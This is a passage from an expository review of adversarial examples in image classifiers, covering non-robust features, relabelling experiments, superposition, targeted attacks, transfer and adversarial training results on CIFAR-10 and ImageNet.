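1. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Its second-to-last layer turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, which they treated as the features that the network uses.
2. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent until its list of numbers was close to $g(x)$.
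3. They gave the resulting image the label of $x$.
4. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified photographs.

The random starting image is meant to break the link between the label and the patterns the robust network ignores. Those patterns should mostly keep the values they had in the starting image, which are unrelated to the new label. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network's features.

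| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing the images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget, so the weakness can't come from the training method alone. The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because it had learned from unusual images. In a similar run, a network scored 62.49% under attack on test images modified in the same way, compared with 48.27% on ordinary ones.

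*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested similar datasets with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the best network kept a robust accuracy of 18.93%, close to the original result. Against L-infinity changes of 4/255, robust accuracy was 12.37% in one case. When the labels were not used to shape the network during training on such images, it fell as low as 0.23%. Filtered data can therefore make ordinary training more robust, but not reliably, and building the data requires an adversarially trained network.

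### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests whether the perturbations themselves contain information about the classes:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target label for each training image. In one version they drew the label at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every bird became a cat and every deer became a dog.
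3. They perturbed each image until the network gave it the target label. The L2 budget was 0.5, an average change of about 2 out of 255 per colour value.
4. They stored the perturbed image with the target label.
5. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the fixed version is a set of photographs in which every label is wrong. Someone who learned from it would call the next bird they saw a cat. The new networks often called it a bird:

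| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, the networks scored 55% with random labels and 44% with fixed labels, so the result doesn't depend on one heavily used test set.

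The fixed version gives lower scores but stronger evidence, as the example with two numbers shows. Suppose the attacker pushes each input towards the opposite label and then gives it that label. $x_2$ always matches the new label, while $x_1$ contradicts it 90% of the time. A new classifier could learn to follow $x_2$, which gives 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs, or to predict the opposite of $x_1$, which gives 10%. If it does well on ordinary inputs, it must have learned from $x_2$, the non-robust feature.

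With random labels, $x_1$ is initially unrelated to the new label. But the attacker also pushes $x_1$ by 0.1 towards that label, which gives it a usefulness of 0.1. A classifier that detects this slight shift will use $x_1$ to predict the labels of ordinary inputs and be right 90% of the time, without relying on any non-robust feature.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with ten linear features taken from a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. A linear model restricted to these features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images after training on the randomly labelled set. This is a minimum, because other robust features may add to the leakage. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. After training on the fixed labels, the same model reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh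 found no sign of leakage in that set.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks trained on fixed labels against the shifted labels, under which "cat" is the right answer for a bird:

| Network used to make the perturbations | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The new network mostly learned the shifted labels from the visible content when the perturbations came from the robust network. When the perturbations came from the ordinary network, the hidden patterns usually outweighed the visible ones. This is good evidence that ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 networks alter patterns that help classify new photographs.

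### Why would one network's adversarial examples fool another?

Two networks trained on different photographs of cats and dogs often learn the same useful patterns, including the non-robust ones. A perturbation that reverses these patterns should fool both networks, even if they have different architectures.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-label images made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. The adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the fixed-label images. Five architectures aren't many, and an architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 could do well on both measures for other reasons.

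The non-robust feature explanation is compatible with the theorem by Vardi and colleagues, in which a single perturbation works on every two-layer network that training could produce from the same data. An input's position along the direction of that perturbation predicts its label, and a small change to the input can reverse the prediction, so the position counts as a non-robust feature. But a robust classifier also exists for the same data, so the feature's presence doesn't explain why training produces networks that rely on it.

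### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and carry no useful pattern. Pushing a photograph of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such changes, Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ and minimised

$$\ell_t(f, x') + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \ell_y(f_i, x')$$

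where $\ell_k(f, x')$ is network $f$'s loss if $k$ is the label. The first term pushes the target network towards the chosen label $t$, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct label $y$.

Nakkiran then checked whether these examples fooled a freshly trained network, and repeated the experiment with fixed relabelling:

| Attack | Success on the target network | Transfer to a new network | After relabelling: accuracy on correct labels | After relabelling: accuracy on shifted labels |
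|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The L-infinity budget was 8/255, and the L2 budget was 2.5, five times as large as in the original experiment. Nakkiran's perturbations worked almost every time on the target network but rarely transferred to other networks. A network trained on the relabelled images learned the shifted labels. So a network can have some adversarial examples that exploit its own quirks and others that exploit real patterns, and which kind an attacker finds depends on the attack.

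In a second example, the images are all black (−1) or all white (1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1 and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network. Overfitting causes the vulnerability here, as it does in the similar task that Tanay and Griffin designed.

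In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to Nakkiran and other critics of their original paper. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing a network's quirks won't be enough to make it robust. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

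### Other objections from 2019

Nakkiran calls the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous, because every dataset has some. Goh gives a way to construct them. Add a third number $x_3$ to the earlier example, equal to 0.001 or −0.001 at random. The feature

$$f = \frac{x_1 + 1000x_3}{\sqrt{2}}$$

has a usefulness of 0.57, but an attacker can change it by more than 70. It is useful and non-robust by the definition, although everything it reveals about the label comes from the robust $x_1$.

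The relabelling experiment is stricter than the definition. An attack on this feature would reverse $x_3$ and leave $x_1$ almost unchanged. A new classifier trained with fixed relabelling would then associate $x_1$ with the wrong label and fail on ordinary inputs. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition is too broad and rely on the experiment to rule out such cases.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions what the experiment shows. Wallace trained a network for only two passes over CIFAR-10, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training images that the first network got wrong, labeled with that network's wrong predictions. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images, even though its training images contained no adversarial perturbations.

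In another test, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothes. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Researchers call training one model on another's outputs distillation. Wallace concludes that the labels contain information about the first network, which lets a new network partly reconstruct it.

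Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can do well on new images only if the first one had learned useful features, which is what they claim. Wallace's result also differs from theirs in how the new network gets its information. In his experiments, the labels come from the first network. With fixed relabelling, the label depends only on the original class, so anything the new network learns about the correct labels must come from the perturbations.

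Another comment in the discussion showed that networks can learn to classify photographs from their finest detail alone. This result fits the claim that images contain useful patterns people don't notice, and it doesn't depend on using an attack to find them.

### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

Li and colleagues suspected that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only when a network trains on labels. They compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from unlabelled images. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

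They trained networks on two kinds of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues' first experiment, one built from a robust network's features and the other from an ordinary network's. They then used the labels to fit a linear classifier to each network's outputs and tested it on ordinary photographs. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the one the same method reached after training on the original images.

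On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with ordinary training but 0.141 with a diffusion model. Robust features scored above 0.85 with both.

Transfer followed the same pattern. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Shared features can therefore explain transfer only between networks that learn similar things from the data, and training on the same photographs doesn't guarantee that.

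These results undermine the idea that non-robust features are as generally informative as the patterns people use. They don't show that non-robust features fail to predict the label, since ordinary training on them still worked fairly well. A method that reconstructs images may leave out a pattern simply because it is faint, since omitting it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error.

### Storing more features than there is room for

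Another explanation comes from research on how networks store information. It assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with $m$ outputs has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from any given input, the layer can store many more than $m$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

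Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to measure exactly. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use a simplified version. The input $x$ is a list of 100 features, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into 20 numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

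Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stores feature $i$. Before the ReLU, the output for feature $j$ is

$$x_j\|W_j\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\,(W_i \cdot W_j) + b_j$$

The sum in the middle is interference from other features. Suppose all 100 directions have length 1 and are spread evenly over the 20 dimensions. The overlap between two directions, $W_i \cdot W_j$, is then typically about 0.2 in size. If one other feature is present at strength 1, it adds at most about 0.2 to the wrong output, and a slightly negative bias can cancel that.

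An attacker can instead change all 100 features slightly, each in proportion to its overlap with feature $j$. If we ignore the bias and the ReLU, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ then changes output $j$ by $\sqrt{100/20}\,\epsilon$, or about $2.24\epsilon$, where $100/20 = 5$ is the number of features per dimension. Without superposition, it could change output $j$ by at most $\epsilon$.

Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension and more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much this matters in practice, since convincing explanations that don't involve superposition already existed.

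Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. First, they trained 30 models and varied how often features were present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and attacks with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input length generally did more damage as superposition increased. The damage dipped where features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so each feature interfered with only one other.

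Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs under attack, so this doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that, apart from their effect on superposition, rarer features should make a model more robust because fewer ReLUs are active. They also trained models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, even though features occurred just as often. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the ordinary one had twice as much average interference as the robust one. But robust models often withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter too.

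### Does superposition matter in real networks?

Nobody can list the true features of a network for photographs, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. These reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few entries in a long list of learned features, which should be harder when there is more superposition. They trained autoencoders on ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, one ordinary and others adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Reconstruction improved as the networks became more robust.

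Gorton and Lewis can't think of another reason for this, but a robust network's outputs may vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, warns that researchers haven't tested the confounds in such measures. The ResNet18 experiment also tests only one direction, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed.

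Stevinson and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that superposition is normal in widely used networks. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 words or word pieces using 4,096. But a CIFAR-10 network is also easy to fool, even though it has only ten classes and its last layer is large enough to represent them separately. If superposition explains that vulnerability, it must occur among the intermediate features the network uses to choose a class.

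According to the 2026 review, the best perturbations lined up with interference in synthetic experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, but their attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the cause. The review also describes experiments with a bottleneck, a layer that forces a network to compress its features. Tightening the bottleneck strengthened the correlation between attacks and interference, while robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly flat. If superposition were the main cause, robustness should have fallen as the bottleneck tightened, unless it was already too low to fall much further.

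Superposition can't explain every adversarial example. Linear classifiers for MNIST have them, even though they have no hidden layer to store overlapping features. Random networks also have them, despite never having learned any features. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the idea that superposition is the primary cause, but say their experiments don't show that it is the only one.

### Hidden patterns or interference?

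The two accounts disagree about what a perturbation contains. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a perturbation that makes a network label a dog as "cat" includes patterns that predict "cat" in ordinary photographs. If interference is responsible, the perturbation may instead activate features that have nothing to do with cats and that together produce the label "cat" only because of how this network stores them.

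Perturbations of the second kind should transfer only to networks that store their features in a similar way. Nakkiran's examples fool one network, but another network trained on them learns nothing, as we would expect if they exploit interference peculiar to the first. Hidden patterns explain the relabelling results more easily than interference does. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in those experiments consist of interfering combinations of useful features, but this explains the results only if the new network combines the features in much the same way. Researchers could test this by checking whether the features that a perturbation activates predict the target class in unperturbed photographs.

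In small examples, each mechanism is enough by itself to make a model fragile. The classifier with two inputs is fragile even though it stores nothing in superposition, and the toy models become fragile even though no feature in their data is fainter than the others.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. Elimadi tested this on synthetic data with features designed to be robust or non-robust. The features that networks dropped had more interference on average than those they kept. On this view, less superposition could be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason it works.

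The clearest test would be to change either the hidden patterns or the interference while holding the other fixed. A network with room for all its features would avoid interference, but hidden patterns would still leave it fragile if it learned from ordinary photographs. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) takes a step towards such a test in language models. It shows that reducing the overlap between features makes it easier to alter one without affecting others, but does not establish whether this would also protect against attacks.

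Changing the data is easier, but the filtered images from the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues can't settle the question. If Elimadi is right, a network trained on those images has fewer features to store, so both less interference and fewer non-robust features may make it more robust.

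## How much harder is it to force a chosen class?

In trained networks, forcing a chosen label is only modestly harder than forcing any error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that it usually took a change 1.5 to 2 times as large.

### From any digit to any other

Papernot and colleagues made one of the first large measurements. They took 30,000 MNIST digits and tried to make LeNet, an early convolutional network, classify each one as each of the nine other digits. Their attack turned pixels fully white and stopped if it had changed 14.5% of them without success. It succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

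White speckles on a black background are easy to see, but people could still read most of the digits. In an online study, participants correctly named 90% of the altered digits when no more than about 14% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% of the originals.

Some digits were harder to change or to imitate than others:

| | Harder | Easier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from this digit | 0, 2, 8 | 1, 7, 9 |
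| Ending at this digit | 1, 7 | 0, 8, 9 |

The attack may explain much of this pattern, because it could only add white. A 1 has few white pixels, which leaves plenty of room for the strokes of another digit, but adding white can't remove the loop of a 0 to leave a 1. A version that could only darken pixels succeeded in just 64.7% of attempts.

Papernot and colleagues also tracked the network's probabilities during the attacks. Harder pairs took more changes to leave the original class, but after that they needed about as many further changes to reach the target as easy pairs did. They link this to the network's greater confidence in some classes. Confidence could explain why some digits are hard to start from, but not why a 1 is hard to reach from most other digits. An attack aimed at 1 may leave the original class slowly because few pixels both lower that class's probability and raise the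 probability of a 1.

To combine success and cost in one number, they defined the hardness of turning source class $s$ into target class $t$ as

$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average share of pixels changed when the attack succeeds at rate $\tau$. They could roughly predict this from the unaltered digits by counting the pixels that would help the target class at the expense of the others. The fewer such pixels a digit had, the harder the target usually was.

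An average over all target classes can hide a wide range of difficulty. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguished between the easiest target for each image, a random target and the hardest target. The easiest case amounts to an untargeted attack.

### What does the choice cost on larger images?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks on their datasets of seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. For each dataset and resolution, they used the network that had best withstood untargeted attacks. They recorded the mean squared change at which 90% of attacks succeeded, both averaged over the target classes and for the hardest target. The table gives these figures as multiples of the untargeted figure, along with the corresponding L2 lengths.

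| Dataset | Image width | Average target, multiple of untargeted | Hardest target, multiple of untargeted | L2 length, untargeted | L2 length, average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 64 | 3.82 | 6.25 | 2.86 | 5.60 |
| VegSeed | 400 | 2.25 | 3.15 | 4.55 | 6.83 |
| Food-30 | 64 | 3.56 | 5.46 | 1.97 | 3.71 |
| Food-30 | 400 | 2.63 | 4.41 | 5.21 | 8.46 |
| ResynthDB | 64 | 3.46 | 6.46 | 0.93 | 1.74 |
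| ResynthDB | 400 | 3.90 | 6.48 | 1.25 | 2.48 |

The multiples look large because they compare the squared lengths of the changes. Even the hardest target required a change only about 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as the one an untargeted attack required. The researchers also tested every pair of source and target classes and found none for which the attack was infeasible in practice.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that forcing a chosen class tends to get relatively easier as images get larger. Food-30 gives the cleanest evidence, because the best network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every resolution. Its multiple fell steadily, from 3.56 to 3.17, 2.92 and 2.63. In the other two datasets, the best network changed with the resolution. On ResynthDB, the multiple fell to 2.27 at 128 pixels, then rose to 2.52 and 3.90 as two other networks became the best. They attribute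 the rise to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations, but the change of network could also be responsible.

The attacks weren't quite equally strong either. The researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but fixed it for the targeted ones, so they may have overestimated how much harder it is to force a chosen class.

### A theorem about chosen targets

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues to targeted attacks. The original proof requires that the wrong labels together cover at least half of the cube of possible images. A single target label may cover much less, so the new proof has two steps.

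Suppose every label covers at least a share $V_0$ of the cube. The first step shows that more than half of the cube lies within a distance $\epsilon_0$ of the target's region, provided that $\epsilon_0$ is slightly more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

If half of the cube were further than $\epsilon_0$ from the target's region, concentration of measure would put nearly all of the cube within $\epsilon_0$ of that half. The target's region would have to fit in the remainder, which would be smaller than $V_0$ and so too small to hold it. The second step applies the usual argument to the half that is close to the target, and shows that all but a fraction $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$ of the cube is within $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon$ of the target's region.

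The extra length $\epsilon_0$ doesn't depend on the number of inputs. It is about 0.86 if the smallest region takes up a tenth of the cube, and only 1.48 if it takes up a thousandth. But an untargeted change with a fixed mean square $\gamma$ has length $\sqrt{n\gamma}$, which grows with the number of inputs $n$. A mean squared change just above the following is therefore enough for a chosen target:

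$$\gamma\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n\gamma}}\right)^2$$

For $V_0 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$, the factor that multiplies $\gamma$ is about 6.5 for an image with 3,072 values and 1.5 for one with 150,528. (The paper's final formula has an unnecessary 2 in front of the square root, which raises the factors to 16.7 and 2.1.)

The guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - Ue^{-\pi n\gamma}$, where $U$ is the highest density of the source class. If ten classes are spread evenly over the cube, $U$ is 10. The guarantee is then almost certain to hold for the larger image, but the bound is negative for the smaller one and so gives no information.

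The lengths don't support the theorem, although the falling multiples for VegSeed and Food-30 seem to. If the classes were spread evenly and the regions were equal in size, choosing a target should add at most 0.93 to the length on VegSeed, 1.04 on Food-30 and 0.86 on ResynthDB, whatever the resolution. It added 2.73 at 64 pixels and 2.27 at 400 pixels on VegSeed, 1.74 and 3.24 on Food-30, and 0.80 and 1.22 on ResynthDB. Either the attacks missed much closer examples or the assumptions are wrong for these images.

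Each class in the researchers' data fits inside a box with a tiny volume, which casts doubt on the assumption of bounded density, as it did for the untargeted theorem.

The assumption about $V_0$ is also open to question. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give every class a substantial share of the cube, but accuracy only requires each region to cover the images in its class, which take up almost no space. If a region were no larger than a box of volume $e^{-\lambda n}$, the extra length would be $\sqrt{\lambda n/\pi}$. This grows with the number of inputs as fast as the untargeted length does, so the ratio of the two would never shrink. The theorem therefore depends on learned regions extending far beyond the images they are meant to contain.

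### How far does a learned class extend?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study what they call a network's perceptual manifold for a class, the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. If this set fills most of the input space, any image will be close to it, and so close to every class an attacker might choose.

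To sample the set, they started from random static and followed the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the number of dimensions in two ways.

The first estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variance $\lambda_j$ of the samples along each of their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

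If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, this measure equals $k$. If one direction has a variance of 90 and ten others each have a variance of 1, the measure is about 1.2, so directions with little variance add little to it.

The second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If $\mu$ is the second distance divided by the first, then in $d$ dimensions the share of samples with a ratio below $\mu$ should be

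$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

The second neighbour is typically about 3.5% further away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14% further in 500. Estimating a high dimension reliably takes an impractical number of samples, and with too few, the method underestimates it.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0%, the results were:

| Estimate | Photographs of one class | Inputs the network confidently assigns to one class |
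|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 of 3,072 |
| Nearest neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 |

Salvatore and colleagues found a similar contrast for larger images. The inputs that a standard ImageNet network classified confidently had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. They also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The participation ratio was above 135,000 both for images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" and for those it matched to a string of random letters.

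These dimension estimates describe how widely the samples are spread. Strictly speaking, the set of images that any network confidently classifies as cats has the full 3,072 dimensions, even if the network is very robust. This is because the network's probabilities change continuously, so each image in the set is surrounded by a tiny ball of others that the network also confidently classifies as cats.

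The comparison with photographs also favours the hypothesis. People would still recognise a cat under faint static, so the set of all images that people would call cats extends in every direction too. Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's set with photographs from a dataset, which doesn't include versions with added static.

### Dimension, distance and robustness

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to show how dimension could affect distance. A class is a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random among $D$-dimensional images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

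$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a mean square of 1/6. The ellipsoid can't reduce this difference in the $D-d$ directions it doesn't extend into, which gives the first term. In the other $d$ directions, a random image is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers about $R$ of that.

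In their simulations with $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. The ellipsoid's size matters as much as its dimension. If $R$ is close to zero, the formula gives $D/6$ for every $d$, so a small ellipsoid is far away even if it spans all $D$ dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is also a distance of about 7, much larger than the change of 0.25 that Paiton and colleagues used to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image. The model makes it plausible that high-dimensional classes are closer, but it doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small.

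They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from RobustBench. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional confident sets, and random static was further from those sets. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio fell to about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. For a few classes with especially low values, such as deer at 80 in one network, the samples began to look like the animal.

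Part of this correlation may come from the sampling method. Random static varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072 before the search begins. If a network reaches high confidence after a tiny change, the final samples are still mostly static and keep nearly the same ratio, so a short distance almost automatically comes with a high dimension. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements from photographs and got slightly shorter distances that followed the same trend across networks. The distance results therefore aren't peculiar to static, but the dimension estimates still come from searches that started from static.

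The probability threshold is another possible confound. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore stricter for robust networks, and the search may have to go further to meet it.

Robustness may not require a large drop in dimension. One network in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Salvatore and colleagues propose reducing the dimension to make networks more robust, but none of their networks had been trained to do that. Training one directly for lower dimension, without adversarial examples, would be a much better test of whether lower dimension causes robustness.

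### Why the chosen label rarely survives transfer

The gap in difficulty between targeted and untargeted attacks is much wider when the attacker has to work on a substitute model. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu et al., 2016) found that untargeted examples transferred easily between ImageNet networks, but targeted ones almost never made the second network give the chosen label. Many more targeted examples produced the chosen label when they were designed to fool several networks at once.

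The classifier with scores of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck shows why. Suppose two networks give a picture these same scores, and a perturbation of length 1.2 raises truck's score to 5.8 on both. On the first network, dog's score stays at 4, so the answer is "truck". On the second, dog's score also rises, to 6.4, so the answer is "dog". The perturbation still changes the second network's answer from "cat", so it transfers as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

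An untargeted example transfers to a second network if that network gives it any wrong label. A targeted example transfers only if the second network gives it the chosen label, which must outscore the correct label and, with 1,000 classes, 998 other wrong ones. Changing features that both networks rely on can make both of them misclassify the input without making them choose the same wrong label.

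An attack can also exploit details that only the substitute has. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 attacks on 16 models. A standard iterative untargeted attack with a budget of 8/255 and direct access to an undefended CIFAR-10 network reduced the network's accuracy from 92.6% to 0%. When the examples were made on an adversarially trained substitute instead, the network's accuracy fell only to 70.3%.

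Attacks designed to transfer better did so on ImageNet but gave no real improvement on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger images make it easier for a basic attack to overfit the substitute, much as a model can overfit its training data. Overfitting probably hurts targeted attacks more, since they depend on more details of how the substitute arranges its classes.

### A few labels attract most images

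Attackers can also look for one perturbation that works on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found perturbations that each changed a network's answer on most natural images. The researchers didn't target any particular label, but the network gave most of the altered images one of a few labels, which they call dominant. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

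This effect can also occur when every label covers an equal share of the space. In a linear classifier, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of label $k$ by $w_k \cdot \delta$, whatever the image. If it raises the score for "dog" the most, pictures of cats, trucks and ships will all tend to be classified as dogs. A deep network isn't linear, but the same thing can happen if a perturbation affects its scores similarly on many images. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the regions' sizes separately, for example by checking how often the dominant labels appear on random inputs.

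## Does training on adversarial examples close the gap?

Training on adversarial examples closes part of the gap. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets almost every attacked photograph wrong, while the best adversarially trained network gets about 74% right. The reasons progress has stopped there are also relevant to why adversarial examples exist.

### A ball around each training example

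*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Madry and colleagues, replaces the loss at each training input with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell_y(x+\delta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. An attack searches for the worst perturbation of each training input, and gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input. This trains the network to give the right answer throughout a ball around each training input, rather than only at the input itself. (In the L-infinity norm, the ball is a cube.) In practice the attack only approximates the worst perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten attack steps,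 so each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

For a linear classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$ and an L2 budget, we can write the worst-case loss exactly:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b) + \epsilon\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Adversarial training shrinks the leftover weights perpendicular to the data, because they make $w$ longer, which raises the loss. The classifier in the earlier example has a training score of 3 and leftover weights of combined length 1. An attacker with a budget of 10 can push that score down to −7, which raises the loss from under 0.05 to about 7.

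Adversarial training directly adjusts the weights that ordinary training never touches, which are one proposed cause of adversarial examples. It should work almost perfectly if those weights were the only problem, but the network also has to generalise its robustness to new images. Training covers only small balls around the training images, and a new photograph almost always lies outside all of them.

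### How robust are the best networks?

In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. The table compares it with an ordinary network, Madry and colleagues' network, and the leading networks on two harder datasets. One of these, CIFAR-100, has photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
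|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
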